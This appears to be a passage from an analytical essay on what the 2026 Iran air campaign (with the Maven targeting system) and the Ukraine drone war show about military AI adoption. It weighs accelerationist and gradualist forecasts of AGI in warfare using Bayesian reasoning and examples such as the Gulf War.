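The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American commanders planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support platform made by the software company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. Software marks possible targets, and people check them. The system then ranks the aircraft or other weapons available for a strike, and an operator can send the order from the same screen. Officers previously moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

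According to one anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, cited in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, older image-recognition software raised the number of targets American forces could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, raised it to 5,000, the official said. The figures measure how fast staff could work, not how many strikes they ordered.

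Actual strikes were far fewer. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gives the White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. That is less than a tenth of the capacity the official claimed, and the older software alone would have been fast enough. According to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, the pace was probably set by aircraft maintenance, crew rest, and the need to find and verify new targets after planners had used up much of the original list.

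On the first day, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets, working from a list that US Central Command had built up over years. That number is often cited as a sign of AI's effect, but Manson told Tech Policy Press that it "doesn't have to be because of AI", although she had separate reporting that Maven was in use. The Pentagon and Palantir would not comment when Al-Monitor (2026) asked how Maven had performed.

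Maven's clearest benefit may be that it reduces the staff needed for targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An exercise is easier than a war, but even a much smaller reduction would free many trained people.

The force moved quickly but still acted on bad information. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. A preliminary military assessment found that intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base, which it had once been. Officials blamed human error, and Klare says it remains unclear whether AI contributed. Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, calculates that 500 targets a day leaves just under three minutes to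 consider each. Many officers work in parallel, so each target received more time than that. His concern still holds, because somebody has to check old records before approving a strike, and faster software gives commanders a reason to allow less time for it.

The bombing did not settle the war either. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and struck American allies in the Gulf. *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) argues that Iran used the strait to come out of the fighting with more leverage than it had before, while Washington "pursued a list of targets". The Washington Institute's *Iran Didn’t Win the War* disputes that Tehran came out ahead. The New Indian Express' *The war that has not been won by anyone* reported that by mid-November a naval blockade was still in place and inspectors still could not establish what had happened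 to Iran's enriched uranium.

Blaming targeting software for that would be unfair. American planners had known for decades that Iran might close the strait, but the administration underestimated its willingness to do so. A system that finds and ranks targets cannot correct a mistaken judgement about what the enemy will do. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a faster targeting process will win wars by itself, and Steckler concludes that Maven has not fundamentally changed how America fights.

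The Iran war gives the accelerationists more support on adoption. Project Maven began in 2017, lost Google the following year after employees protested, and took nine years to reach a major war. Claude took much less time. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring the language model to classified networks, and the military was using it in a major campaign about sixteen months later. Palantir also says that Maven's user base doubled every six months for more than two years. A country in no danger of conquest therefore adopted new AI quickly when it fitted into work its officers already did.

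Even then, a political dispute interfered with the Pentagon's use of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Several competitors have since agreed to supply classified networks, but officials acknowledged that replacing Claude inside Maven would take considerable work.

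### If one side controlled the air

Sceptics' more basic objection to treating Ukraine as a model is that two armies with weak air forces are fighting along a static front. Oxford's Changing Character of War Centre attributes the long ground war, with its trenches and tactical drones, to Russia's failure to win control of the air. On this view, NATO would bomb the drone crews, their depots and their factories, so its ground forces would not have to fight as Ukraine's do.

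Bronk makes the practical case for this view. Where aircraft can get through, a guided bomb costing $20,000 to $30,000 can destroy an armoured vehicle, a bunker or a warehouse, and one jet can carry several. Existing factories can make such bombs in quantity. He therefore thinks NATO should use drones mainly to help its aircraft and artillery get past Russian air defences. If the alliance relied on small drones instead, it would be up against Russia's strongest defences, because no army has more practice at stopping them. He also argued that Ukraine was still losing ground despite its skill with drones. That was true in August 2025, but Russia's advance has since almost stopped, and better use of drones seems to be part of the reason.

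The objection is even stronger for a war in the Pacific. AEI expects that early in a war between America and China, both sides' stealth aircraft would get through air defences in ways that neither Russia nor Ukraine has managed.

Zagorodnyuk bases his reply on his point that control of the air now differs by altitude. NATO defines air superiority on the assumption that enemy interference will come from aircraft and missile batteries, but destroying these would leave the small drones flying. He thinks Russia would use the drones to isolate parts of the front and make NATO's air power much less decisive.

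Other writers doubt that NATO could count on controlling the air. Anders Puck Nielsen of the Royal Danish Defence College, whose view appears in Odessa Journal's *Avoiding a static front line in a Russia-NATO conflict may be impossible*, rejects the assumption that the alliance could avoid a static front. *Drone Warfare And Officer Training* argues that Russia might keep NATO from fighting the way it prefers, as Ukraine did to Russia in 2022.

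The war in Iran is a partial test, because American and Israeli aircraft controlled the air over large parts of the country within about ten days. Iran fired more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days and far fewer after that, partly because the bombing had destroyed launchers and stocks. It could still hit energy sites in the Gulf. Air power greatly reduced the threat but did not remove it, which partly supports both Bronk and Zagorodnyuk. However, no large armies met on the ground, so the war cannot show whether troops under friendly aircraft could cross a zone full of FPV drones.

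### Rheinmetall and the "housewives"

The argument over whether Ukraine's methods suit richer armies became a public quarrel in March 2026. Armin Papperger, who runs the German tank and artillery maker Rheinmetall, told The Atlantic that Ukrainian drone makers were "housewives" with 3D printers in their kitchens. "This is not innovation," he said. He compared their work to playing with Lego and named the company Skyfall among his examples, according to United24 Media.

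Reuters' *Ukraine hits back against Rheinmetall CEO's housewives' drones comments* (2026) reported President Zelensky's reply that if every Ukrainian housewife could make drones, every one of them could run Rheinmetall. His adviser Oleksandr Kamyshin wrote that such drones had destroyed more than 11,000 Russian tanks. This is a Ukrainian claim, and other weapons may have helped destroy some of those tanks. Rheinmetall, which has a joint venture in Ukraine, then expressed its "utmost respect" for the Ukrainian people's efforts.

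Papperger was right that most of these drones contain little new technology. Zagorodnyuk accepts that they are simple, and says their makers keep them that way so that units can build them in quantity and change them often. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition is better evidence than either side's rhetoric. A few weeks before the quarrel, Skyfall and the British firm Skycutter came first in its opening phase with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten ahead of the runner-up. The judges scored qualities such as ease of use and speed of production, on which a simple design does well. The result shows that the American military now wants the kind of drone Papperger dismissed, though not that drones can replace Rheinmetall's tanks.

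### An alliance that means to defend

How much NATO needs to change also depends on whether it would be attacking or defending. Drones have so far helped defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to move and moving soldiers are easier to see. A commenter on the forum post *NATO is dangerously unaware that its military edge is slipping* adds that an attack drone is used up like ammunition. A tank force that wins a battle with few losses can move on to the next, but a force of attack drones must bring up new drones first.

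Another participant argues that a war that bogged down would suit NATO, because the alliance exists to defend territory and has far more people and money than Russia. On this argument, NATO could hold Russia off even if it learned slowly, provided it had enough drones and trained crews at the start. The post itself claims that Britain's army had fewer than 450 FPV drones in August 2024. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day by Steckler's figure, and at that rate 450 would last a little over an hour.

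That reassurance would also disappear if Russia moved first. If Russian troops seized a strip of a Baltic state and dug in behind their own drones, NATO would have to attack to get it back, as its battle group was trying to do at Hedgehog. Steve Feldstein also warns that drones don't always produce a stalemate. He argues that they do so between evenly matched armies, but that in Gaza, where Israel was far stronger, drones and AI-generated target lists helped the attacker.

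## What the war can and cannot show about the pace of future AI

The boldest forecasts about military AI concern systems far more capable than those flying over Donbas. These forecasters expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at almost any mental work, and then superintelligence, which would far outdo them. Some cite Ukraine as proof that military AI moves quickly from idea to battlefield, and others treat it as a limited early example of what is coming. Two of the best-known forecasts make little or no use of the war.

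### How forecasters of advanced AI use the war

Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and documentary director, relies on the war most heavily. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) he points out that Ukrainian makers now measure product cycles in weeks, and he expects AI to take over much more of the fighting. He argues that no human staff could direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day, that people react too slowly to stop an attack by 10,000 drones, and that chips are becoming cheap enough to put on every drone. He concludes that AI will favour large powers, because future drone forces will depend on military models running in huge data centres.

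The evidence from Ukraine supports only part of this. Small changes to radios and software do arrive within weeks, but most attacks still involve one crew and one drone, and nobody directs a drone army from a data centre. Other writers go beyond the evidence in the same way, but more briefly. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, quotes Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, who called autonomous weapons "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation". Gardels, in *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*, writes that the war has changed the nature of warfare as the first with AI-assisted precision drones; however, most of the drones that changed this war had no AI guidance.

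Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, treats the war as a lower bound. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that drone warfare has already arrived, but is not yet fully autonomous and is "a tiny fraction of what might be possible with powerful AI". He imagines millions or billions of armed drones, each carrying a capable AI and all coordinated by a stronger one. A country with such AI could also use it to design better drones, build them faster and protect them against jamming.

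The war establishes a minimum for what cheap drones can do to an army. The minimum it establishes for AI is much lower, because human pilots and commercial parts achieved most of the effect. Neither minimum is evidence about the timing of future AI, and Amodei does not use the war to date his forecast.

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, reaches a similar conclusion in *Situational Awareness*, though he doesn't use Ukraine as an example of what a technological lead does in battle, despite writing in the war's third year. He expects automated scientists to produce a century's worth of military inventions in less than a decade. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. By his figures, the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed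 more than 3,000. His more recent example is an Iranian missile attack on Israel, which Israeli and allied defences almost entirely stopped.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company automates its own AI research. It is based on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and on about 25 tabletop exercises. The chapters up to April 2027, by which time AI does all the company's coding, do not mention Ukraine. The officials in those chapters care most about cyberwarfare. In late 2026 the Pentagon adopts AI slowly because of bureaucracy and its purchasing process, as a gradualist would expect. This does not slow AI progress in the scenario, because the speed-up happens inside the company's data centres.

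A forecast of how fast AI improves can reasonably leave Ukraine out, since drone strikes are poor evidence of that. Leaving it out is harder to justify when the forecast also covers whether having the best AI leads to winning a war, because a long war between two modern armies should provide some evidence about that.

OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) covers only frontier systems that plan and reason. It excludes image recognition and "late-phase targeting", which is most of what AI does on a Ukrainian drone. In its hypothetical example, AI has made undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress at the old rate, and submarines designed to hide for decades might no longer be able to. The drone war offers no comparable case, because its armies mostly armed and improved products that were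 already on sale.

Some AI risk researchers are interested in the war mainly as a place where skills spread. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that smaller wars speed up the AI competition between great powers by showing them what works. It also discusses Mexican cartels, whose drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022 and whose members have reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones. But the attacks had multiplied before those reports appeared, and the paper concedes that "what has transferred so far is human skill, not AI knowledge".

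### Horowitz on breakthroughs and adoption

Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon under President Biden, takes the evidence from Ukraine seriously but doubts that advanced AI will bring a sudden jump. He told ChinaTalk that he has long been "extremely bullish" on military AI. He thinks cheap, accurate weapons have opened an era of precise mass in every domain, from space to the sea. In his view, Ukraine is also showing at scale that autonomy defeats jamming, which specialists had only predicted. Although he says the case for using autonomy this way had been obvious for decades, armies did not do so until a war made them.

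Horowitz sees two weak assumptions in the claim that AGI will transform war at once. The first is that AGI will arrive at a single moment and immediately solve problems that nobody could solve before. AI may instead keep improving without such a moment, and people may still be arguing in 15 years about whether AGI exists, because they tend to stop calling something AI once it works. The second assumption is that a technical breakthrough is the same as government adoption. Horowitz fears that American companies will make the breakthroughs while budgets, bureaucracy and Congress slow the military down, and that China will get the technology later but put it to use faster.

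He compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which changed national power through thousands of uses and economic growth. He says that even with ten thousand tireless Einsteins at work, nobody could tell in advance which advances would come when. They might produce stealthier materials, batteries good enough for laser weapons, or sensors that find submarines.

Others who have worked in American defence make a similar point about adoption. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mostly on how well armed forces assimilate it, and compared an army that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between America and China, including one to reach the frontier first and another to bring AI into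 national security organisations.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, uses Ukraine to argue that even a fully adopted AGI would bring limited gains. An AGI would make better decisions than people, but enemies in war learn to be unpredictable, so even the best decisions often fail. It might find the route through a prepared defence with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy. It would also act faster than people, but in Ukraine every innovation has led the other side to invest in countermeasures such as jammers or nets, and weapons survive so briefly that the rate of resupply would limit an AGI too. Weisiger expects the gains to be large against an unprepared army and smaller against an advanced one.

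### If AI speeds up adoption as well

Horowitz's argument is strongest if AI speeds up invention and nothing else. For example, a new drone might take two months to design and another ten to mass-produce and teach crews to use. If AI made the design work ten times faster, the total would fall only from 12 months to 10.2. If AI also doubled the speed of production and training, the total would be 5.2 months.

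Amodei expects AI to speed up manufacturing as well as research. This is the best reply to Horowitz because it treats adoption as one more kind of work that AI could do. AI agents could write the software that connects a new weapon to old systems, plan production and coach the crews. Ukraine copied cable-guided drones far faster than it could mass-produce them, which shows how much there would be to gain from faster production.

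But the same case also shows what AI would have to overcome. Ukraine was waiting for fibre, factories and money, which better ideas do not directly supply. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* lists factory building times and regulation among the bottlenecks that sceptics expect to slow automation even if AI improves quickly. Nobody has yet shown how much AI can shorten the time it takes to build a weapons factory.

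An advantage that needs very little adoption would avoid this problem. Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman hacking could shut down an opponent's forces before the leading country had deployed its superintelligence widely. A small team with computers could attempt this without waiting for a new doctrine or a production line. Weisiger counters that Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal in Ukraine, yet its hackers never disabled the country. He adds that no AI could reliably reach computers that aren't connected to a network.

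Russia's hackers were people, however, so their failure is only weak evidence about much more capable AI. Isolating a network also makes it hard to attack, but not impossible. The Stuxnet worm reached isolated machines at an Iranian nuclear plant, although Horowitz points out how hard that was. The reply to Horowitz is therefore more convincing for software and cyberattacks than for weapons that have to be built. The American military's quick adoption of a language model for the Iran campaign also supports this.

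### When an observation favours one view

Both camps can explain nearly everything that has happened in Ukraine, so it is easy to mistake a good explanation for evidence. An observation supports one view over the other only if it was more likely under that view.

Numbers make this easier to see. Take someone who thinks it equally likely that the accelerationists are right and that the gradualists are. Suppose some event had a probability of 0.8 if the accelerationists are right and 0.7 if the gradualists are. In 200 imaginary worlds, 100 of each kind, the event happens in 80 accelerationist worlds and 70 gradualist ones. Seeing it should therefore raise confidence in the accelerationists from 50 per cent to 80 out of 150, or 53 per cent. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.1, the event would happen in 60 worlds of one kind and 10 of the other, and confidence would rise to 60 out of 70, or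 86 per cent. The accelerationists predicted this event less firmly, and it still supports them far more, because only the ratio matters:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability if accelerationists are right ÷ probability if gradualists are right)

Bayes' rule also helps explain why the camps can watch the same war and still disagree. An event that has a probability of 0.8 if a hypothesis is true and 0.7 if it is false raises one person's confidence in the hypothesis from 10 per cent to about 11, and another's from 90 to about 91.

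Some striking events provide almost no evidence about the pace of AI. One is the remote-controlled attack near Lyptsi, which Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade called the "first documented machine-only ground assault", according to CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield*. An army short of infantry would try such an attack whether or not AI was about to transform war.

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that each AI developer gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. He calls the growth of drone use in Ukraine "empirical validation" of this, because it happened despite international talks on weapons. But two armies already at war would almost certainly build more drones even if governments at peace could agree on AI, so the growth barely tests his theory.

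The table below applies the rule to seven observations. The probabilities are illustrative judgements, and a reader who disagrees can put in others.

| Observation | Probability if accelerationists are right | Probability if gradualists are right | An even bet on the accelerationists becomes | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones became the main cause of casualties within about two years | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% | Fast change, but with almost no AI |
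| Each army copies or counters most innovations within months | 0.8 | 0.7 | 53% | Both camps expect it in a long war |
| Drones needed to destroy a tank rose from three to seven | 0.6 | 0.7 | 46% | Defenders adapt, as gradualists stress |
| The front has barely moved since May 2026 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 46% | New technology can also favour defence |
| AI guided at most one hit in eight in early 2026 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 38% | Slow start after nearly four years of war |
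| Autonomous weapons were still rare in late 2026 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 36% | At least one forecast expected large numbers by now |
| AI-guided strikes rose tenfold during 2026 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 67% | Growth this fast is hard to square with decades |

The tank figure is a Ukrainian estimate that Small Wars Journal reported in December 2025. It partly counts against the gradualists, because seven FPV drones still cost far less than a tank. The well-known observations about casualties and the static front are weak evidence about the pace of future AI. The three most informative observations are all about AI itself, and they support different conclusions.

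Multiplying all seven ratios would move an even bet to 44 per cent, but with so few independent observations, small differences in judgement can change which camp the evidence favours. The rows on guided hits and autonomous weapons partly describe the same fact, that software took a long time to become good enough, and leaving out the second gives 58 per cent. Keeping every row but putting the tenfold rise at 0.8 against 0.2 would give 61 per cent.

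### From small models to frontier AI

All seven rows concern a war in which AI mostly meant small models on cheap computers, so they are weaker evidence about frontier AI. For example, the tenfold rise in guided strikes might have a probability of 0.6 if frontier AI is about to transform war and 0.5 if it is not, since small guidance models could spread in either case. This evidence would increase the probability of such a transformation from 50 per cent to only about 55 per cent.

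The gradualists' evidence should be discounted too. A frontier model does not have to fit on a drone's small computer, so the failures of guidance software are weak evidence of how well that model would plan a campaign or design a weapon. However, Pruet and colleagues write that the boundary between specialised and general systems is blurring, and if general models become small enough to run on a drone, the evidence from Ukraine will become more relevant.

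The war is most informative about how long armies take to adopt a new technology once it exists. Millions of drones were in use within about two years of the first FPV attacks, which is a good guide to how fast an army under threat can adopt cheap equipment that its soldiers already partly understand. It is a poorer guide to how fast armies would adopt equipment invented by an AI, because hobbyists would not have been buying it for a decade beforehand.

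### Evenly matched armies and a one-sided lead

The gradualist case relies heavily on countermeasures, which both sides in Ukraine could produce because they were evenly matched. Amodei accepts that drones can counter drones, but he thinks a country would need comparably powerful AI to defend against powerful AI, because without it the country could not match its opponent's weapons in quality or quantity. If he is right, a war between equals cannot show what would happen when one side is far ahead, and Weisiger's argument from Ukraine applies only while rivals have similar capabilities.

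Whether they would stay close is uncertain. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Horowitz for ChinaTalk, said that catching up took roughly three years for the hydrogen bomb but takes about three months for an AI model. The debate over the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a rival can train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. If AI leads last three months and a weapon takes ten months to field, the rival will usually have similar AI before the weapon is in use. Amodei expects the opposite because each generation of AI can help design the next, so a small lead could grow.

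The war in Ukraine cannot settle whether AI that designs its own successors would give one side a lasting lead, because no drones in the war do this. The closest examples of a one-sided lead are in the Black Sea and in satellite internet, where Ukraine's advantage lasted much longer than the advantage from a new jammer or radio band usually does. This mildly supports Amodei's view, although neither lead came from AI.

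### One unfinished war

The evidence also comes from a single war, and its apparent lesson has changed repeatedly. In *The Allure of Technology*, Levin, a US Air Force lieutenant, recalls that in February 2022 most observers expected Russia's superior technology to win the war in three days. A year later, many expected superior Western technology to carry Ukraine through the Russian lines in Zaporizhzhia region within a week. Levin concluded that technology alone cannot prevent a war of attrition. Somebody writing in the summer of 2025, when Russia was advancing and cable-guided drones were closing Ukrainian roads, would have drawn different lessons from somebody writing now.

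With only one war, it is also impossible to separate the effects of the technology from those of the armies that used it. Ferguson attributes Ukraine's success to AI and drones, but he also says Ukraine is prevailing "only because of Russia's incompetence and inferior AI technology". If Russian incompetence explains much of that success, the same drones would achieve less against a better army. He then reasons that America could have destroyed most of Iran's military assets with tens of thousands of AI-enabled drones a day. No army has ever done this, and the war in Ukraine is weak support for it because drones in such numbers produced a deadlock there.

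### Who supplies the evidence

Many of the people who describe the war's lessons gain from a particular answer. Bayes' rule shows how much to discount their claims. Suppose a company would announce an 80 per cent hit rate with a probability of 0.9 if its guidance were excellent, and 0.6 if it were merely fair. The announcement then raises the probability that the guidance is excellent from 50 to 60 per cent. An independent trial that would find the same rate with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 would raise it to 89 per cent. Claims from interested sources are still evidence, but much weaker evidence than the same claims from a source with nothing to gain.

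Ferguson relies heavily on counts from Ukraine's military command. For his claim that Russian casualties now vastly outnumber Ukraine's, he cites a private remark by an investor in Ukraine's defence industry. The AI companies have interests of their own. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, attended President Trump's inauguration and the next day bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Amodei wants a ban on selling advanced chips to China on security grounds, but the ban would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

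Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, argues that hopeful and frightening stories about AGI both help to sell AI products, and that defence contractors and purchasing offices benefit from the fear of losing a race. He is right that this calls for suspicion. But he puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero", and the motives of people who predict AGI cannot show that it won't arrive. Gradualists can have interests too. For example, the head of a tank maker dismissed Ukraine's drones.

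### What observers learned from the Gulf War

The 1991 Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner chose as his model, is also a warning about drawing lessons from one war. Precision weapons disabled Iraq's command system, and satellite navigation let American armoured divisions cross an empty desert and surprise Iraq's Republican Guard. The ground fighting lasted about 100 hours. An article in Military Strategy Magazine describes how observers took the victory as proof of a revolution in military affairs, and how two analysts announced in 1993 that "Cyber war is coming". Western planners came to expect short, precise wars that small expeditionary forces would win from a distance. Another contributor to the magazine contrasts that expectation with Bakhmut, the town that Russia took in 2023 after months of street fighting.

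Observers of the 1991 Gulf War were right that the coalition's technology worked, but wrong to assume that it would work as well against anyone. Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that Iraqi errors, such as badly prepared positions, had let the new weapons perform almost as they did on a test range, and that the same technological lead would have helped much less against troops who dug in and hid properly. Aschenbrenner's comparison has the same problem, since a few years' lead in superintelligence might also count for less against a competent enemy. People who generalise from Ukraine may make the opposite mistake of assuming that a deadlock between two similar armies would also hold if one side were far ahead.

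Expecting short wars also affected what militaries bought. Levin reports that the US Air Force cut its order for JDAMs, kits that turn ordinary bombs into guided ones, from 16,800 to under 2,000 in its budget request for 2022. It considered its stocks comfortable and wanted the money for more advanced systems.
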